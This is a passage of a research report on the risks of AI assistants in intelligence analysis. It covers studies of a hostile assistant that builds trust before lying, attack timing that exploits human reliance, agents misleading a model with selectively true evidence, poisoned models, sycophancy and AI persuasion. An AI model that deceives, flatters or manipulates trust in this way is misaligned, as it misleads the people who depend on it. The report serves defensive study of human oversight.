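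Musaffar and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge the team better than the people in it. They gave the recorded games to four models: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received a record of who had been right in earlier rounds, everyone's answers in the current round and the players' chat messages. It then divided 100 points among the four team members. The researchers withheld the question because the model might have learned the answer in training.

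DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams over the 25 rounds, and the other three models scored slightly lower. The attacks significantly lowered the scores of all four models, even though their instructions warned that one or more teammates might be malicious and said to give such teammates no points. The human players had no such warning.

GPT-4o mini did almost as well with the last three rounds as with the full record, but noticeably better when it could read the players' chat logs. A player might say in the chat that she is guessing, which her record of right and wrong answers doesn't show.

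The scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell the most during the attack. Musaffar's team suspects that an early mistake in a chain of reasoning grows with each step built on it. The study also acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that these models had the highest scores before the attack and so had more to lose. A judge who gives a reliable assistant 60 points loses more when the assistant starts lying than one who gives it 30. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models that had relied on the assistant equally before the attack.

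The replay also differs from a real attack on a language model because the assistant had planned its lies for human players and could not adapt them to the model reading the record. An attacker that could accurately predict how DeepSeek-R1 assigns trust might have done more damage.

All four models are now old, and there seems to be no published repeat of the game with the leading models of late 2026. The nearest later work, Promptfoo's *Truthful Montage Collusion* (2026), is an entry in a vendor's security database and tests a different attack. It describes how AI agents can mislead a model with pieces of evidence that are each true, because the model tends to join them into one coherent story. The tests covered 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were not the strongest available either. The results support the suspicion that reasoning gives an attacker something to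 exploit, but they don't measure how a model's trust in a teammate changes over many rounds.

### When distrust protects and when it harms

Most research on attacks against AI leaves out the person who reads the output. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and found 9 that dealt seriously with human factors, about one in a thousand. The list covers only one branch of security research and may miss work by psychologists.

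They argue that testing the model alone can overstate the danger when the user would notice the error and overrule the machine, or understate it when a run of good answers has made her stop checking. Each visible error also makes her rely less on the AI, so the next attack is less likely to work, and an attacker who strikes too often loses his influence over her decisions.

In their simplest model, a person relies on the AI until an attack, then uses her own judgement for every remaining task. The attacker can strike once in ten tasks. The earlier the attack, the more tasks she does without the AI, from nine if it comes on the first task to none if it comes on the last. The table applies their formulas to two cases, one with the accuracies from their simulation and one with figures close to those of the trivia game.

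| Accuracy of person and AI | Wrong decisions, no attack | Attack on the first task | Attack on the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 90%, AI 80% | 20% | 19% | 28% |
| Person 42%, AI 75% | 25% | 62% | 33% |

In the first case, an early attack slightly improves the results, because the person stops trusting the assistant and relies on her own judgement, which is more accurate. In the second, the same loss of trust makes the results much worse, because she abandons an assistant that was much more accurate than she is.

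An analyst can be in both positions on the same day. If she doesn't understand the language of an intercepted call, her assistant is the better translator, and an attacker gains by making her doubt it. But she may be the better judge of why the army would move the 9th Brigade now, and the attacker then gains by keeping her trust in the assistant until an important decision.

Fan and colleagues then simulated a sequence of ten tasks with up to ten attacks and no human participants. Two attacks did the most harm. Further attacks added no harm or reduced it, because the simulated person had stopped relying on the AI. The most harmful timing was one attack at the beginning and one at the end, with honest answers between them to restore trust, and the least harmful was two attacks in a row.

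This result depends heavily on how the simulated person behaves. Her reliance after each task is 80% of its old value plus 20% of the score she gives the latest answer, and she uses the AI only if her reliance is at least 0.70. In the comparison of timings, an attacked answer scores 0.3 and an honest one 0.7. Leaving other influences aside, one attack lowers her reliance from 0.80 to 0.70, so she still uses the AI. An immediate second attack lowers it to 0.62. Honest answers then bring it closer to 0.70 but never reach it, so she never uses the AI again. A slightly different threshold could change which timing works best.

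Fan and colleagues did vary several of these settings. Better human judgement reduced the harm more than a better AI did, and people who needed little persuasion to rely on the AI were easier to attack. They describe their rules for how people rely on the AI as simplified, and did not check them against real users. They believed they were the first to exploit changes in trust over a series of decisions as a means of attack, although the trivia experiment had appeared as a preprint months earlier.

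The trivia players reduced the AI's share of the points over several rounds instead of dropping it after one bad answer. If analysts behave the same way, an attacker has more than two chances to deceive them. But the comparison is only partial, because the players never had to choose between accepting and rejecting the AI's answer, as an analyst does when writing "The 9th Brigade has probably moved."

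### When the truth comes late or never

The trivia players always learned the right answer within minutes. An analyst may wait months to find out where a brigade was in October, and she may never learn why it moved. Without that feedback, she has little chance of noticing that her assistant has begun to mislead her.

The trust formula gives a rough idea of the delay's effect. In each case, the player again starts with a trust of 0.64, and the assistant gives 15 false answers in a row. The cases differ only in when she finds out that an answer was false.

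| When she learns that an answer was false | Trust before the 15th false answer | Average trust over all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next question | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Five questions later than that | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Ten questions later than that | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Never | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last row is still too optimistic if she counts an answer as right whenever nobody has disproved it. 15 false answers then raise her trust to 0.83.

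Delayed feedback also makes the attack harder. Both trust models require data on who was right in each round, and Musaffar and colleagues point out that real tasks seldom provide this. They write that such limits make their attack "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios", but they also suggest that its effect might be greater where people get no immediate feedback. Both can be true, because an attacker without feedback can't plan his lies round by round but also has less need to, since the lies hardly affect the analyst's trust.

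The attacker does need control over the assistant for as long as the deception lasts. Musaffar's team built the assistant and could choose its answer in every round. The foreign army with a fake local newspaper has nothing like that control, since it can't decide when the assistant will retrieve the article or make the assistant behave well in between. An insider, or someone who has tampered with the software between the model and the analyst's screen, comes closer to having it. An attacker would also come closer with a poisoned model that lies only about certain subjects, if he could produce one.

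In one respect, the game probably understates how much a lying assistant could influence analysts, because its assistant could only pick answers, while one that drafts paragraphs can also argue for them and cite sources. But the game also makes lies harder to catch, because trivia questions are unrelated and a lie about English counties never conflicts with the next answer. A false report that the brigade's vehicles are at a repair plant has to fit the fuel order, the satellite photographs and whatever a human source says next week. Analysts also have tradecraft, time and colleagues who review their drafts, but the experiment can't show how much these help.

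The general sequence of good service, growing trust and a late reaction should carry over best, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to trivia. The 24% figure should not carry over, because it depends on the scoring rule, how weak the players were without the AI and how quickly they learned the truth.

An analyst can get some of the missing feedback by checking a random sample of answers against evidence that the assistant did not supply. If she checks five of the 15 false answers in the example, her trust falls to 0.38 instead of staying at 0.64. But this works only if the false answers are among those she can check. If she can check only ten of the 15 answers, and the assistant tells the truth in those ten and lies in the other five, checking all ten raises her trust to 0.79.

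An attacker can exploit this just by knowing which answers she can't verify. He doesn't need to predict her trust. She would do better to keep a separate record of the assistant's accuracy for each kind of question. A hundred accurate translations are a good reason to trust the next one, but little reason to trust the assistant's judgment that the 9th Brigade's commander is bluffing.

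## Whether human reviewers catch a wrong machine

Few attackers can control an assistant closely enough to manage an analyst's trust for weeks. But every assistant makes some accidental errors, and agencies rely on people to notice them. Reviewers probably catch planted errors no more often than accidental ones, because planted errors tend to be more plausible.

### The case for a human reviewer

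An analyst has information that her AI assistant lacks. She may remember that the 9th Brigade trains near the border every October, or have heard from a colleague that its commander is in hospital. She can also refuse to give the minister a firm answer when the evidence is too weak. If her judgement proves wrong, the agency can ask her how she reached it and hold her responsible, which would make little sense with software.

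The research review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that Mukhopadhyay and Luther oppose autonomous AI where one error can spread into later steps. They see human checkpoints as reflecting who is legally accountable in intelligence work.

People can also make the result more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time and an AI system alone 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers were right 90% of the time. They evidently had some sense of when to trust the AI.

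Military accidents show that human reviewers can both accept a machine's errors and reject its correct output. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Accepting errors lowers the catch rate *c*, and rejecting correct output raises the wrongful override rate *u*.

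### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Each person practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. After most answers, the person saw a recommendation from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

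People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the higher rate in the middle group with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These figures show who defers to a machine, but they can't show who catches its errors, because a changed answer can be a correction or a mistake. During practice, the participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

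In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9%. Both percentages appear to be out of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. In rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

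The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of their practice answers right against the public's 52%. If both groups did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, the cadets were right in about 69% of the rounds with wrong advice and the public in about 34%. Skill at the task accounts for 25 points of that 35-point gap, and greater resistance to the machine for only 10. Practice had no time limit, so the 69% and 34% figures are probably too high.

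Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure seems to include rounds in which a person was right from the start and had nothing to change, so it may not show strong distrust of AI. Advice was right in about half the rounds, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean turning down almost nine pieces of right advice in ten, and the cadets can't have started out wrong nearly that often.

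The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser, switching almost twice as often when they were told it had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, though they can't prove it. The public's answers also date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### When the team does worse than the machine

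The aircraft task is a single problem, but Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared. The same researchers repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

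| Comparison | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the earlier review, combinations gained 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time alone.

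Creative tasks, such as writing, gave better results than choosing from a fixed list, where the loss was 0.27. An analyst does both, so she may gain from letting the assistant draft a paragraph about the brigade but lose from letting it influence whether she writes "probably" or "almost certainly".

The newer review also has weaknesses. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The comparison with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Still, two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion.

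### How often doctors catch a wrong answer

No published study seems to have measured how often working intelligence analysts catch an AI assistant's mistakes. Doctors are a reasonable substitute because they also make judgements from incomplete evidence and are accountable for them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors used CORA, an assistant that retrieves medical texts and cites them, much as an analyst's assistant cites news sites. Each doctor answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, the doctor saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. The published counts are detailed enough to separate CORA's right answers from its wrong ones.

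| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right alone | Doctor right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In the accuracy formula, *a* is 0.875, *c* is 0.34 and *u* is 0.10. CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy by 12 points, but they still did 5 points worse than CORA alone. Where CORA was wrong, it lowered their accuracy from 52% to 34%. In 61 of the 67 wrongful overrides, the doctor was wrong at first and kept that answer although CORA had the right one.

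Review can still be worth having as insurance. With these values of *c* and *u*, the doctors would do better than the assistant alone if its accuracy fell below about 76%, which an attack could easily cause. But this assumes that the catch rate stays at 34%, and a competent attacker would try to lower it.

An attacker might get a reviewer to accept a wrong answer by attaching citations that seem to support it. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had first answered correctly, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously.

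Relying on citations normally makes sense. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the sources thought they supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But support from a planted source, such as the fake local newspaper, is misleading because the answer it supports is false.

Other studies of medical professionals found similar catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This is the closest of these studies to an attack, since the researchers deliberately built up trust before supplying the errors. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested clinicians who used a decision aid.

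| Reviewers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology doctors | 89.6% | 33.7% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Experience helped the radiologists a good deal, but even the most experienced missed more than half of the errors. Part of the gap between the two columns may exist because the cases were harder, rather than because reviewers deferred to the machine. CORA's errors, for instance, were on questions that the doctors also found harder when they worked without it.

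An agency that reports only how often AI advice does harm overall could miss that its reviewers catch very few of the AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a trial of AI help for lung pathologists, reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. That is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could hardly mislead anyone. By the same measure, the dermatology doctors lost a right answer in only 3% of decisions, although they missed two thirds of CORA's errors.

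The evidence closest to an analyst's own work is thin. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* cites a ten-person study in which professional threat hunters, who look for hidden intruders in computer networks, judged adversarial content to be genuine. The review uses this to argue for keeping people in the process, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt how much they will catch.

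### Explanations, agreement and haste

When an assistant explains its answer, the reviewer has more to check but may also be more easily convinced. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased advice. However, the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained its answer.

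Part of the disagreement may come from how easy the explanations are to check. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task. If the assistant points to twelve vehicles in a satellite photograph, the analyst can count them. But she has no similarly easy way to check an explanation of why the brigade's commander is bluffing, and a fluent one may only make her more confident.

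An assistant can also mislead by agreeing too readily (sycophancy). Analysts often reveal what they think in their questions. An analyst who asks "Why has the 9th Brigade moved to the border?" assumes that it has moved, and a sycophantic assistant will look for reasons for the move instead of questioning whether it happened.

The dermatology results suggest why sycophancy matters for the catch rate. When the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. In the 44 cases where both were wrong at first, no doctor ended up right. A reviewer catches an error mainly because her own view conflicts with it, and a sycophantic assistant removes that conflict. The hostile assistant in the trivia game did this on purpose when it agreed with the best player's mistakes. CORA's answers didn't depend on what the doctor had said, so the dermatology experiment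 can't show how much sycophancy lowers *c*.

Haste probably also makes reviewers less likely to catch a machine's errors, though researchers have mostly measured effort and workload rather than deadlines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested data labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they had a favorable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes research which found that people skip their own checks especially under cognitive load.

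In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds put people under time pressure and also hid more of the aircraft. Someone who can see less of the aircraft has a good reason to take advice, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### What a persuasive assistant can do

CORA only gave the doctor an answer and some sources, whereas a chatbot can also respond to objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well leading models persuade. In the first three, each participant discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated a position on it from 0 to 100 before and after.

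Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still raised agreement more. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible pound, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

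The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. An analyst who spent two minutes on each claim would need about 74 minutes to check the longer conversation and about 24 to check the shorter one.

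The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of claims that were false and people's feeling that the other side had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

These were members of the public giving opinions on policy, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. An analyst is answering a question of fact and can look for other evidence. Her training may also make her harder to persuade. But she may face this kind of persuasion even if her own assistant isn't compromised, for instance if the foreign army runs a chatbot that poses as a helpful railway worker on a messaging app.

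Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is of little help if the minister decides about the border the next morning.

### Testing the analyst and the assistant together

Hood (2023) argues in *The Devil You Don’t Know* that an agency learns too little from testing the software alone if an assistant's value depends on how people respond to it. Hood works at the agency that analyses satellite imagery and wrote the monograph for the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. He wants managers to measure the joint decisions of person and machine as well as the machine's own error rate.

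In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, assistant A makes fewer mistakes than assistant B, but its polished answers discourage the analyst from checking them. Assistant B shows its evidence in a form the analyst can check quickly.

| | *a* | *u* | *c* | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.900 |
| Assistant B | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.917 |

An agency that tests only the models would buy A, although its analysts would do better with B. The difference would grow if planted sources lowered both assistants' accuracy by 0.20 and nothing else changed. Teams would then score 0.726 with A and 0.845 with B.

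Hood supports his case with two sets of experiments. In the first, people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format changed each time. Their answers afterwards suggest they did so deliberately. This matters for the CIA's plan to buy from several vendors, because an analyst who moves between unfamiliar screens might question the recommendations on each one less.

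The second set involved experienced professionals, who were more accurate when recommendations came with more explanation but engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated systems. When they could choose how much explanation they received, they were more accurate whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Hood concludes that having the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation.

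With fuller explanations, the professionals said they relied more on the AI, but their decisions showed no such change. An agency therefore can't find out how much its analysts defer to an assistant by asking them. Hood did this research in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so his results about formats and explanations need repeating with assistants that hold a conversation. His argument for joint testing doesn't depend on those results, and the dermatology experiment supports it well.

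### Whether AI weakens analysts' own reasoning

All these experiments measured right and wrong answers over a short period. In June 2026, the CIA's journal published an article warning of slower damage. According to the article, earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data or faster processing, but generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It can influence how an analyst frames a question and which explanations she considers with each new draft.

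According to the article, analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and accept it uncritically when they are busy. Junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence. AI assistants may also steer everyone towards the most common interpretation, although analytic tradecraft values dissent. The proposed remedies include labels that separate the AI's contribution from the analyst's, and using several models so that they don't all lead to the same answer.

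The article reports no measurements of analysts. Its point about authoritative text fits the medical experiments, but the losses in mentoring and dissent are predictions from a theory of how people think with tools and colleagues. Those predictions could be right. Suppose five analysts judge independently whether the brigade has moved, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of one assistant that is right 80% of the time, each analyst is right more often, but the majority is right less often. Nobody is left to disagree when the assistant is wrong, and an attacker has to mislead only one system.

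Supporters of adoption expect the opposite, because an analyst who no longer spends her morning translating posts and sorting duplicates could use that time to test a second explanation or argue with a colleague. The article itself accepts that translation and filtering suit AI. Hood adds that demands on the intelligence agencies have grown faster than their capacity, so without help some questions would get hardly any analysis.

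This depends on the assistant saving time and on the analyst spending the saved time well. Medical trials give limited evidence that assistants save time. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' scores were almost the same, at 76% and 74%. In a later trial, described in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.

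Neither result shows what people do with the time they save. An intelligence agency could find out by giving an assistant to half of its analysts, setting both groups similar questions, and comparing how many original documents each group opens and how often its members disagree before they settle on a draft. If the group with the assistant finishes at noon and then receives twice as many questions, the saved time will not have improved the judgement about the 9th Brigade.

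## Training and structured methods for analysts

Even an analyst with time to spare needs a good way to question her evidence. Intelligence services had rules and techniques for this long before they had AI assistants, and some of them address deception directly. Most, however, are meant to correct the analyst's reasoning, whereas a fake newspaper changes the evidence she reasons from.

### What the US standards require

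The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets its rules for analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203. It issued the directive in 2007 and approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023. The 2015 text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, contains nine tradecraft standards, four of which bear on planted material:

- Analysts describe how credible their sources are. The factors they can consider include a source's access, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and "possible denial and deception".
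- They explain their uncertainty and express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "probably" means a chance of 55% to 80%.
- They keep information apart from assumptions. If a draft relies on the train video being recent, it should say so and explain what would change if the video were old.
- They assess plausible alternative explanations and name indicators, which are future observations that would make one explanation more or less likely.

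An analyst can follow all four and still believe the fake newspaper. She might honestly describe it as a local news site with no known bias. The standard raises the catch rate *c* only if writing that description prompts her to find out who runs the site, or if an editor reads it and asks. Finding out takes a few minutes per source, so she has time to do it for ten sources but not for 200 posts. In a flood of posts, she will probably describe them as a group and not describe the planted one separately.

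The 2015 text of Directive 203 doesn't mention AI, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers back to that directive on analytic bias. The Belfer Center (2024) has called for an update that makes clear who is responsible for the analysis. An article in The Cipher Brief proposes that the standards also cover the data that goes into an AI system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. A separate US standard already covers how intelligence officers cite generative AI, according to Federal News Network. It also directs agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to MeriTalk. A citation to the assistant shows an editor that software wrote the summary, but the editor also needs to see which site the summary came from to catch the fake newspaper.

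### One planted report in a table of hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. She marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, allowing for the item's credibility. She then counts only the inconsistent marks, and the hypothesis with the fewest is the most likely.

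The table below applies this to the 9th Brigade after a new satellite photograph shows a field hospital near the fuel depot. C means consistent with the hypothesis, I means inconsistent (one point against it), and II means highly inconsistent (two points against it). The marks are invented, and the table does not yet account for the possibility that the movement was staged.

| Evidence | Moved to the border | On exercise | Under repair |
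|---|---|---|---|
| Half-empty vehicle park | C | C | C |
| Fuel order for a depot near the border | C | C | I |
| Human source: soldiers are on leave | I | I | C |
| Field hospital near the depot | C | I | I |
| **Points against, first four items** | **1** | **2** | **2** |
| Local paper: vehicles are at a repair plant | II | II | C |
| **Points against, all five items** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

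A move to the border has the fewest points against it until the analyst includes the newspaper article, after which repair has the fewest. She has followed the procedure correctly and reached the answer the foreign army wanted.

Weighting evidence by its credibility could prevent this. If she gives the article less than half the normal weight, the border stays ahead. But she has to know that the site deserves less weight, and nothing in the table shows that.

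The wording of the row also affects whether it contradicts a hypothesis. "The vehicles are at a repair plant" contradicts a move to the border. "A local news site reports that the vehicles are at a repair plant" does not, because an army on its way to the border has a good reason to plant that story. A British defence handbook gives analysts a more useful question to ask: "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would this evidence be?" *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that this departs from standard ACH. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the army plants such a story if it is moving to the border, and a 20% chance that a local site reports a genuine repair. The article then favours the border by 3 to 2. If it appeared instead in an old and independent paper, where the army had only a 2% chance of planting it, it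 would favour repair by 10 to 1.

Giving deception its own column creates a different problem. A staged movement could explain all of the first four items, since the army can empty a vehicle park, order fuel on a line it expects others to tap, send the soldiers on leave and put up some hospital tents. The deception hypothesis would then have no points against it and rank first. An elaborate enough deception is consistent with almost any evidence, so counting inconsistencies can't show how likely it is. The analyst also needs to estimate how often this army stages movements, and ACH gives no guidance on using such base rates.

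ACH helps more against planted evidence in a later step, the sensitivity check, in which the analyst tests how far her conclusion depends on particular items or assumptions. She can remove each row in turn. If she removes the article, the border hypothesis leads again, and if she removes the message from the human source, border and repair are tied. Removing any of the other three rows leaves repair in front. Her answer therefore depends on two of the five items, and she can spend her time finding out where those two came from and whether they share an origin.

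Filling in the table takes longer as the evidence grows. With four hypotheses, 30 planted posts would add 120 marks, or an hour's work at 30 seconds each. If the analyst lets her AI assistant fill in the marks, the planted material could influence the scoring as well as the evidence.

### What the tests of ACH found

The best-known trial with working analysts gives ACH little support. Dhami and colleagues randomly divided 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation into two groups, one of which learned ACH in a half-day session. Most of the analysts were fairly new to the job, and their average experience was 14 months. All 50 had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each tribe.

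| Share of analysts who | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Checked how their conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

The fourth row includes only 16 of the untrained analysts, because the others left too little to compare. In the last row, the difference of about 3 points has a rough 95% interval from −24 to +29, so the trial can't rule out that ACH greatly helps or harms accuracy. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The training apparently also drew attention away from the tribes' sizes, which mattered for the right answer in this task.

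The trial did not directly test how analysts handle deception, because the instructions told them that the captured man had taken a truth serum and so all the information was accurate. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a clear-cut problem should work on an ambiguous one. That reasoning is fair for ordinary accuracy, but the sensitivity check is most useful when an item of information may be false. Many more of the trained analysts carried out this check, partly because only they had been instructed to do it.

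A later experiment tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the US intelligence case on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give evidence too much weight because of when it arrives. However, the groups were small, and the study's power calculation put the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect below 50%. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor, but this version of ACH did not include those judgements in the final score.

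Other trials had broadly similar results. Dhami and colleagues describe a trial by Maegherman and colleagues in which 191 law students assessed a suspect's guilt. Students trained in ACH did no better at looking for exonerating evidence than those who had only read about cognitive bias, and only a third of the ACH group used the table. An older study of 24 people by Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in novices but not in people with analytic experience, who had shown less of it to begin with.

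The table layout used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) may be a poor choice. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence in different formats. Judging by their answers, 62% of those who saw an ACH-style table relied only on supporting evidence, compared with 39% of those whose table had the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns. Software could make that change without extra work for the analyst, but the tasks had only two hypotheses, and the result needs to be repeated with more.

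Analysts may also need less correction than ACH's designer assumed. In a second study, Dhami's team tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who used no special method. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence. When the stated credibility of the evidence changed, 83% changed their answer accordingly, but the researchers had labelled each item's credibility as high, medium or low. If analysts respond equally well to such labels in real work, what they lack is the information needed to assign the labels, such as the date the fake newspaper's site first appeared.

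Simpler exercises may bring more benefit for the effort than a full table. The 2019 paper on ACH cites a study by Lord and colleagues in which people dismissed conflicting evidence less often after imagining how they would have reacted if it had supported the opposite conclusion. An analyst could ask herself whether she would have believed the fake newspaper if it had reported the brigade at the border. This takes seconds, so an attacker gains little by adding to her workload. The same paper cites a study by Morewedge and colleagues in which one session of a video game reduced bias for at least two months. Neither study involved an adversary.

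### Handling the assistant like a human source

Three writers with careers in intelligence propose in The Cipher Brief that people should treat generative AI as a case officer treats an informant. Two of them once ran sources whose detailed and confident reports checked out for months. It later emerged that the sources had been filling gaps with guesses about what their handlers wanted to hear. An assistant can do the same, so the writers recommend choosing a model for its record on a specific task, asking what it assumes, and requesting the best argument against its answer. After each use, the analyst would record:

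1. the question she needed to answer;
2. the exact prompt;
3. the assistant's output;
4. which parts of it are reliable, uncertain or unsupported;
5. what she believes independently of the AI;
6. what she will do;
7. later, whether the analysis held up.

The last entry would supply some of the feedback that analysts usually lack, and a separate track record for each kind of question. The fifth entry probably comes too late. In the dermatology experiment, no doctor who started with a wrong answer corrected it when the AI was wrong too. An analyst should therefore write down her own view before she sees the output, because afterwards she may no longer have an independent view to record.

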